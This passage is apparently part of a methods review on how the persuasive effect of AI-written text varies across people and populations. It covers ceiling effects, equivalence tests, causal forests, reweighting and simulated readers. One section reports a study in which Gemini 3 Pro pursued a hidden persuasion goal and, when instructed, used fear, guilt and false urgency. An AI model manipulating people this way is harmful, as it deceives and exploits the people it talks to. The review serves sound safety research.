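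### Floor and ceiling effects

A rating scale can also create moderation when some participants start near its maximum. Suppose an article strengthens everyone's belief in a false claim by 12 points. Without the article, half the low scorers on the CRT would be at 70 and half at 96, while half the high scorers would be at 50 and half at 76. The low scorers who start at 96 should reach 108, but the scale stops at 100.

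| Group | Average without the article | Average with it, if the scale had no limit | Average with it, on the real scale | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 83 | 95 | 91 | 8 |
| High scorers | 63 | 75 | 75 | 12 |

If less reflective people start near the top of the belief scale, an article can seem to persuade reflective people more even though it moved everyone equally. A larger sample would only make this false result look more certain. The risk is greatest when the trait is strongly related to initial belief, as reflection is to belief in some false headlines. An article arguing against a claim few people believe can cause the same problem at the bottom of the scale.

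Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing claims that people in a pilot study rate near the middle, and by reporting how many ratings are at either end. Rohrer and Arslan also recommend models that match the scale. A censored regression treats a rating of 100 as "100 or more". An ordinal regression suits scales with a few options, such as "probably true" and "definitely true", because it doesn't assume that the steps between options are equal.

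These models assume that beliefs can extend beyond the end of the scale. That is reasonable if 100 means "strongly agree", because two people who choose it may differ in how strongly they agree. It is less reasonable if participants are giving the probability that a claim is true, since nobody can be more than 100% certain. People who start near certainty then have less room to move, and the smaller effect is real, but it doesn't show that they resist arguments better.

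Yes-or-no outcomes, such as signing a petition, raise a similar problem. In an example from Rohrer and Arslan, a mentoring programme cuts the share of remote workers who quit from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the share of on-site workers from 46.0% to 32.1%. The programme helps on-site workers more in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but it helps remote workers more as a proportion of those who would have quit (76% against 30%). Logistic regression, the usual model for such outcomes, uses a third scale, on which the effect is also larger for remote workers. Researchers running a petition study should therefore choose the scale in advance. Percentage points are the natural choice for estimating how many extra people will sign.

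### Showing that a trait makes no meaningful difference

A non-significant interaction can mean that the trait doesn't matter or that the study was too small. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* therefore counts such a result as evidence against moderation only if the study had high power to detect the smallest difference that would matter. Researchers have to choose that difference in advance. Calculating power from the effect the study happened to find doesn't help, because a small estimate always makes the power look low.

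An equivalence test makes this reasoning explicit. Suppose a team decides that a slope smaller than 0.05 in either direction is too small to matter. It then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out slopes of −0.05 or below and the other to rule out slopes of 0.05 or above. Both tests succeed when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The table gives three possible results.

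| People | Estimated slope | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.01 | −0.11 to 0.13 | Inconclusive |
| 12,544 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | No meaningful moderation |
| 40,000 | 0.025 | 0.01 to 0.04 | Some moderation, but too little to matter |

The first two studies have the same estimate, which would be non-significant in both under an ordinary test. Only the larger study supports a claim that the trait makes no meaningful difference. In the third, the slope differs significantly from zero, but the equivalence test also succeeds, and both conclusions are correct.

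Ruling out a slope of a given size takes slightly more people than detecting one. If the true slope is zero, the smallest slope to be ruled out must be 2.93 standard errors from zero for 80% power, so N is about 34.3 divided by the square of that slope. Ruling out a slope of 0.05 therefore takes about 13,700 people.

Unreliable measurement pulls the estimated slope towards zero, which makes it too easy to claim equivalence. With a reliability of 0.6, a slope of 0.05 on the measured trait corresponds to 0.065 on the true trait. To make a claim about reflection itself rather than scores on a particular test, researchers should divide both ends of the interval by the square root of the reliability before comparing it with the equivalence limits.

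Choosing the limit is the hardest part. A team that sets it at 0.3 can declare almost any trait irrelevant. A team can justify its limit by explaining what it would mean in practice. If the average effect is 0.2, a slope of 0.05 means that the text moves people one standard deviation above average on the trait by 0.25 and people one standard deviation below by 0.15. If that gap wouldn't change whom a safety team tries to protect, 0.05 is a sensible limit.

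### Searching without a chosen trait

Researchers who have many traits and no strong prediction can use a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for combinations of traits that go with larger or smaller treatment effects. The forest consists of many decision trees. To build each tree, an algorithm looks for the trait and cut-off that split participants into the two groups whose treatment effects differ most. It then splits each of those groups in the same way, until the groups become too small. One branch might end with anxious people under 30 who have low CRT scores.

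A single tree is unstable, because a few different participants could change its first split and everything below it. The forest averages thousands of trees, each built from a random part of the sample. In the standard version, each tree uses some participants to choose the splits and others to estimate the effects, so a chance pattern that produces a split doesn't also inflate the estimated effect. The forest can then predict the treatment effect for anyone whose traits are known.

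Such a method can find patterns that researchers would not have specified by hand, including thresholds and effects that depend on several traits at once, but it needs a lot of data. Liu and colleagues tested related tree-based methods on simulated data in which the effect followed a simple curve along one trait. With 1,000 observations, the uniform intervals of one such method almost always included zero. With 10,000, its estimates were close to the true effect. In another simulation, with abrupt jumps and complicated combinations of variables, the tree-based methods did much better than a method built on smooth curves. Persuasion experiments with a few hundred people are unlikely to benefit from such methods.

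Whichever method is used to search for subgroups, the largest estimated effect will usually be an overestimate. Suppose a text has a true effect of 0.2 on everyone, and a search divides 2,000 people into 20 groups of 100. Each group's estimate has a standard error of 0.2, so the largest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.57 on average, nearly three times the true effect, by chance alone. Reporting only that group would wrongly suggest that its members are unusually easy to persuade.

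Using separate participants for the splits and the estimates reduces this problem inside each tree, but researchers still choose which forest settings to keep and which group to write about. A fresh sample removes the effect of those choices. Researchers fix the forest, use it to predict a treatment effect P for each new participant, and fit:

Y = a + bT + cP + dTP

d should be close to 1 if the predictions are accurate and close to 0 if the forest found only noise. Setting aside a random part of the original sample before the search works in the same way, but it leaves fewer people for both steps and tests the forest on the same articles. If one article about phone batteries happened to alarm young people, the pattern would reappear in the participants who were set aside. Testing the forest on new people and new texts is therefore stronger.

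## What can the results say about a population?

Even an accurate estimate of moderation describes only the people who took part in the experiment. A safety team usually wants to know about a larger group, such as all the adults in a country.

### Reweighting a sample

Suppose an AI-written article moves belief by 4 points among people with low CRT scores and by 2 points among people with high scores. If 30% of the sample are low scorers, the average effect is:

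0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6

If 60% of the population are low scorers, the average effect there would be:

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2

This calculation is called reweighting. The sample and national averages differ by 0.6 points, which is the difference between the sample and the country in the share of low scorers (0.3) times the difference in effect between low scorers and everyone else (2 points). If either difference were zero, the sample would give the right average. A sample that differs greatly from the country can therefore still be accurate if the text has about the same effect on everyone.

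Reweighting makes estimates less precise. In this example, each low scorer counts 0.6/0.3 = 2 times and each high scorer 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 times, so the result depends heavily on a minority of participants. The estimate from a sample of 1,000 is only as precise as one from 700 people drawn in the right proportions.

The calculation also assumes that low scorers in the sample respond to the article as low scorers elsewhere would, which could easily be wrong. People on survey panels are paid to read and have practice at it, so a low scorer on Prolific may read more carefully than one who has never taken a survey. In Talk2AI, the 29% who completed four long conversations probably enjoy writing more than people with the same education who dropped out.

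Researchers also need to know how common the trait is in the population. Censuses record education, age and region, but not cognitive reflection or personality. Without knowing the population's share of low scorers, researchers can conclude from the example only that the average effect is between 2 and 4 points.

Weighting by education instead does very little to correct a sample's unrepresentative CRT scores. Suppose a sample is half a standard deviation above the population in both education and CRT scores. In Stieger and Reips's data the two correlated at about .21, so weighting the sample to match the census on education would lower its average CRT score by only about 0.21 × 0.5, or 0.1 standard deviations, leaving it 0.4 above the population. The quotas in Stefkovics and Gere's 27-country study have the same limitation.

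Researchers sometimes report that weighting made no difference. *How does progressivity impact tax morale?*, an experiment with over 30,000 people in eight developing countries, weighted its results by age and gender and found almost the same effects without the weights. This suggests that age and gender mattered little for those effects, or that the sample already had about the right mix of both. But only 20% to 67% of the population in those countries used the internet, and weighting cannot show how the rest would have answered, because they were never in the sample.

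### Do online samples give the right differences between groups?

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, compared 27 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples with repeats on Mechanical Turk. Most of these nationally representative samples came from a panel that recruits people through random phone numbers or addresses and gives internet access to those who lack it. The researchers estimated treatment effects for 16 groups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party, but had no data on cognitive reflection or personality.

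For each group, they plotted the effects in the original experiments against the effects on Mechanical Turk and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean perfect correspondence. The slopes ranged from 0.71 for liberals to 1.01 for moderates. For education, they were 0.93 for people without a college degree, 0.87 for college graduates and 0.72 for people who had been to graduate school. The two effects differed significantly in 59 of 393 pairs, about three times as many as chance would produce. No pair had significant effects in opposite directions.

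These slopes don't show that Mechanical Turk gets the differences between groups right. In this invented example, the numbers are treatment effects in points.

| | Representative sample | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, graduates | 10 | 11 |
| First experiment, non-graduates | 11 | 10 |
| Second experiment, graduates | 2 | 3 |
| Second experiment, non-graduates | 3 | 2 |

For each group, the results from the two samples agree well because the first experiment moved everyone more than the second did. But within each experiment, the group that moved further differs between the samples.

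In the real data, group effects within a single experiment were mostly uncorrelated between the two samples, and the slopes were positive in some experiments and negative in others. Coppock and colleagues argue that most group effects were close to the experiment's average, so the remaining differences were largely noise and there was little variation to reproduce. The pattern of moderation differed significantly between the two samples in only two of the 27 pairs.

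According to *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, the paper's total of 101,745 responses counts everyone in each survey wave, but its analyses used 69,599 observations. This doesn't change any estimates, but it means the experiments averaged about 1,300 observations each. With two equal groups, an experiment of that size has only about 15% power to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the groups' treatment effects. The paper is therefore good evidence against large differences between demographic groups, but weak evidence against small ones.

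Coppock and colleagues concede that larger samples would find differences, but argue that differences that take such large samples to detect can't be big. That is a good answer for someone who wants the average effect in a country, but less reassuring for someone looking for a small group of very persuadable people, because broad categories such as "women" or "aged 40 to 59" would hide them.

### How much does persuasion vary at all?

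If Coppock is right that persuasive information moves everyone in the same direction by about the same amount, the mix of people in a sample hardly matters.

Most of the support for his claim comes from demographic and political groups. Coppock and colleagues say that the small differences between these groups make them sceptical of large differences on unmeasured traits. But suppose the treatment effect falls by 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation of CRT score. With a correlation of .21 between education and CRT scores, the effect would fall by only about 0.02 for each standard deviation of education. An experiment could therefore find no difference by education even if the treatment effect varied considerably with cognitive reflection.

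Targeting adverts by group can only help if groups respond differently, so research on targeted advertising is another way to look for differences. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested targeting in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. In the first phase, over 23,000 people watched one of many video adverts about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or saw only basic information about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advert would work best on whom. In the second phase, more than 5,000 new people saw the best advert overall, a random one, one the model had picked for them, or the basic information alone.

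MIT News reports in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* that choosing adverts by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best advert. Using more characteristics did not increase this advantage. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

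This result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Coppock's claim, though a percentage can make a modest difference sound large. If the best single advert moved support by 3 points, a targeted one would move it by 5.1. Targeting can increase the effect even if everyone moves in the same direction, as Coppock says they do. The result also differs from those of Hackenburg and Margetts and of Argyle and colleagues, whose experiments found no clear benefit from AI-customised messages. A plausible reason is that Tappin and colleagues had data on which adverts had worked for which people, while the language models customised messages without such data.

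Critics also object to assuming by default that a treatment affects everyone equally. In *To Change the World, Behavioral Intervention Research Will Need to Get Serious* (2020), a statistician recalls that every model taught in their 1980s training had a constant treatment effect, and admits that statistics textbooks, including their own, still begin that way. The post describes a prominent psychologist defending a paper that relied on 100 women from the internet and 24 undergraduates. Generalising from such a sample makes sense only if nearly everyone responds alike, which researchers can't test with that sample alone.

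*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes a related complaint about social media research, that it focuses on average effects and neglects the groups that campaigns target. It cites a large field experiment in which an advertising campaign had no average effect on turnout but different effects on different groups. However, turnout is a behaviour and much of Coppock's evidence concerns attitudes, so both could be right about the outcomes they study.

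The best guess is that persuasive effects have the same direction across demographic groups and differ modestly in size. There is too little evidence to make the same guess with any confidence about people who differ in cognitive reflection or neuroticism.

### Google DeepMind's three-country study

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three countries and three topics. All 10,101 participants came from crowd-working platforms, with 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India.

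In the policy experiments, participants considered a proposal of national interest, such as reforming farm subsidies in India. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements. They gave a first answer from 0 to 100, learned more, and answered again.

A third of the participants learned by turning over cards that favoured one side. The rest talked for at least five exchanges to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. They gave the other version the same goal without the tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Participants could then act on their final view, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a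 bonus payment.

The table combines the three countries. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the AI.

| Outcome | Cards | AI without instructions to manipulate | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
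| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI did best in finance and worst in health, but the health cards were unusually persuasive. They were written as reviews from other users, which may appeal to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Part of the gap between topics therefore comes from differences in the cards the AI was compared with.

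In the policy experiments, telling the model to manipulate raised the share of its replies that contained a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but made no significant difference to the outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. The experiments did not randomise individual tactics, so this could mean that such appeals backfire or that the model used fear when a participant was already resisting.

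Indian participants differed significantly from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, which covered two measures of belief and two of action in each subject area. British and American participants differed from each other in only five of 12. In both policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to become more convinced of their initial view, but more likely to take an action such as signing a petition or giving up money.

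These comparisons pooled the cards with both versions of the AI, and the appendices never break the results down by country and condition at once, so we can't tell from the published figures whether the AI's effect differed between countries. Pooled results can be misleading, as in this invented example, where a third of the people in each country see cards and two thirds talk to an AI. The figures are the share who sign a petition.

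| Country | After cards | After AI | Effect of AI | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 26.7% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 46.7% |
| C | 30% | 25% | −5 points | 26.7% |

A test on all participants would find a large difference between A and B, even though the AI had the same effect in both, and no difference between A and C, even though it had opposite effects there.

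Anyone with the individual answers could estimate the interaction between country and condition, but only imprecisely. In the policy experiments, the AI raised petition signing by about 6 percentage points compared with the cards. With 1,024 participants in India and 1,217 in Britain, the study had 80% power to detect a difference between the AI's effects in the two countries only if it was about 12 points or more, twice the average effect.

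Even a clear interaction would be hard to attribute to the participants themselves, because those in India considered different policies and funds. The Indian risky fund could gain or lose 30% in a year, compared with 25% for the British and American one. The bonus in the policy experiments was $3, £3 or ₹180, which buy different amounts. The petition always matched the participant's final view, so differences in signing may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions in general.

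Adapting the materials to each country was reasonable, since a question about Indian farm subsidies would mean little to people in Leeds. But it means that a difference between countries could come from the people, the topics or the incentives. Stefkovics and Gere used the same pool of news items in all 27 of their countries and estimated the difference between AI and human versions separately in each. They found little difference in any of them, although they tested AI wording rather than AI arguments for one side of an issue.

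### Markers and causes

If a text persuades people with low CRT scores more than people with high scores, the score helps to predict the text's effect. But the score may not cause the difference, because low scorers also differ from high scorers in other ways.

Personality traits correlate with each other even more strongly than education and reflection do. Pratelli and Petrocchi (2025), in *Evaluating the Simulation of Human Personality-Driven Susceptibility to Misinformation with LLMs*, reanalysed the answers of 336 Americans and found that neuroticism correlated at −.55 with extraversion, −.51 with conscientiousness and −.40 with agreeableness. Suppose a text's effect grows by 2 points for each standard deviation of extraversion and depends on no other trait. A study that measured only neuroticism would find that the effect shrinks by 1.1 points for each standard deviation of neuroticism,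 and might wrongly conclude that neuroticism itself makes people harder to persuade.

Measuring more traits helps, but the result then depends on which ones the researchers include in the model. In the same data, extraversion on its own was almost unrelated to discernment, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones (−.06, well within chance), but when the model included the other four traits, more extraverted people were clearly worse at it.

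A marker is often enough for a safety team. If people with little schooling are more affected by a scam text, the team can put warnings where those people will see them, whatever the explanation. But changing the marker may not change the effect. Practising trick questions would raise someone's CRT score but might not help them resist an article. Testing whether training reduces the effect would take a second random assignment, for example by training half the participants to look for gaps in arguments and then checking whether the text persuades them less.

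A marker that works in one population can also fail in another, which undermines reweighting. Suppose a text moves people by 2 points if they have learned to check sources and by 4 if they haven't. In one country 80% of graduates have learned this, and in another 40% have. In both countries, 20% of non-graduates have.

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Effect among graduates | 2.4 | 3.2 |
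| Effect among non-graduates | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Difference | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Researchers who estimated the effects in the first country and reweighted them by education to match the second would get the wrong estimate for the second, even with perfect census data. The effects within each education group differed between the countries because education was a proxy for something else.

### From groups to individuals

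A difference between groups shows little about any one person. The lecture notes for *QTM 385*, a university course on experimental methods, give an example with three people. Their scores are 1, 2 and 3 without a treatment and 4, 5 and 6 with it, but an experiment can't show which two scores belong to the same person, because different pairings fit the same data.

| | First person | Second person | Third person |
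|---|---|---|---|
| Score without treatment | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Effect, if scores with treatment are 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Effect, if they are 6, 5, 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Effect, if they are 6, 4, 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The average effect is 3 every time. The treatment might have moved everyone equally or moved one person five times as far as another.

The article described earlier moves low scorers by 4 points on average and high scorers by 2. If the effects on individuals in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a randomly chosen low scorer would be more affected than a randomly chosen high scorer only 56% of the time. If the groups were the same size, about 40% of the people whom the article moved by more than 20 points would be high scorers, and a team that protected only low scorers would miss them. The standard deviation of 10 points has to be a guess because nobody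 can observe the article's effect on an individual.

### How long do the results last?

A treatment effect depends on the text as well as its readers, and AI-written text changes as new models are released. Danry and colleagues' estimates for cognitive reflection, for example, are based on text from GPT-3, which dates from 2020. There is no particular reason to expect the differences between groups to stay the same with newer models, even if those models are more persuasive overall.

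If reflective people resist a text because they notice gaps in its arguments, a better model that leaves fewer gaps could weaken their resistance. Readers also change as they get used to chatbots or learn to distrust them.

Repeating a study with a new model can't by itself show whether a different result comes from changes in the readers or in the writing. Researchers could include some of the original texts each time. If the old texts have lost their effect, readers have probably changed. If the old texts work as before and the new ones work differently, the difference comes from the writing.

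### Can simulated readers fill the gaps?

Language models can answer surveys as if they were particular people, so researchers might be able to test a text on thousands of artificial readers with any mix of traits. These readers could stand in for groups missing from the experiments, provided they respond as real readers do.

Pratelli and Petrocchi tested this for personality and false news. They used a study in which 336 Americans filled in a 30-item Big Five questionnaire and rated 12 true and 12 false political headlines. They simulated each participant by giving a language model that person's questionnaire answers and having it rate the same headlines. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with two formats for the answers and two settings for how random the model's output was.

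The table shows how each trait correlated with discernment. The ranges cover the four versions of each model, and an asterisk marks human correlations that would rarely arise by chance.

| Trait | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .35* | .04 to .19 | .46 to .53 |
| Conscientiousness | .12* | .01 to .11 | .55 to .61 |
| Extraversion | −.06 | .12 to .24 | .35 to .45 |
| Agreeableness | .19* | .02 to .21 | .41 to .59 |
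| Neuroticism | −.02 | −.21 to .05 | −.59 to −.52 |

GPT-4o reproduced the direction of the relationships found in real people for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. For extraversion and neuroticism, it produced strong relationships that real people didn't show. The result for openness was less consistent when the researchers looked only at belief in false headlines.

Pratelli and Petrocchi conclude that the simulation partly works. They report a cosine similarity of .87 to .94 between most sets of artificial readers and the humans on the three traits that mattered for people. Cosine similarity compares the pattern of the correlations and ignores their overall size. High scores are also easy to get, since a simulation in which all three traits had the same positive correlation with discernment would score .92.

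That is close to what GPT-4o produced. Its five correlations are similar in size, and in each one the socially desirable end of the trait goes with better judgement. They seem to reflect a stereotype that nice, calm, organised people are also good at spotting false news. Pratelli and Petrocchi point to earlier evidence that language models favour desirable traits. The failure is serious for neuroticism, because a team that relied on the simulation would have tried to protect anxious people from a weakness that the human data don't show.

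The test also concerned ratings of headlines and included no persuasive text. A simulation could reproduce who believes what and still get the treatment effects wrong.

In a more recent study by Akbulut and colleagues, conversations with simulated participants correctly showed which of two versions of an AI was more manipulative, but greatly overstated how often each used manipulative tactics. Besides testing the AI on people, the researchers had a language model play participants with high or low expertise who were inclined either to accept the AI's suggestions or to resist them. When instructed to manipulate, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to the simulated participants, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real ones. Without that instruction, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think the gap arose because the simulated participants behaved differently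 in conversation.

Artificial readers are still a cheap way to prepare an experiment, for example by finding confusing questions or claims that everyone already believes. Pratelli and Petrocchi recommend confirming any result on a small human sample before acting on it. But a small sample is not enough to test moderation, for the reasons in the previous section. Creating more artificial readers doesn't help either, because more answers from GPT-4o only give a more precise estimate of how GPT-4o responds, not of how people respond.

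### What researchers may write

Simchon and colleagues extrapolate from their simulation of personality-matched adverts that moving from the worst match to the best would persuade another 11,405 of every 100,000 people. They add that fractions of a percentage point often decide elections. But rating an advert is different from changing a vote, and the claim also depends on how open the voters are, how badly matched their current adverts are and what the other side's adverts would do.

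The sentences in the table are about an invented study in which British adults from an online panel read articles by one AI model. The articles moved low CRT scorers by 4 points and high scorers by 2, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.5 to 3.5.

| Researchers may write | They may not write | What the second sentence would need |
|---|---|---|
| "Among our participants, the articles moved low scorers 2 points further than high scorers (0.5 to 3.5)." | "People who don't stop to think are twice as easy to persuade." | Evidence that reflection explains the difference, a representative sample and a much narrower interval |
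| "If 60% of adults would score low, and effects within each group carry over, the average effect would be 3.2 points." | "AI articles would shift British opinion by 3.2 points." | A measured share of low scorers, and data on who would read the articles, what else they would read and how long the effect lasts |
| "CRT scores helped to predict the effect." | "Teaching people to reflect would protect them." | An experiment that randomises the teaching |
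| "We found no clear difference by neuroticism, but can't rule out one of 3 points." | "Neuroticism makes no difference." | An interval that lies wholly within limits set in advance |
| "Low scorers moved further on average." | "This test identifies people whom AI can manipulate." | Evidence that the test predicts effects in new people, and how often it is wrong |
| "These results are for articles that this model wrote in 2026." | "AI persuades less reflective people more." | Similar results from several models, topics and years |
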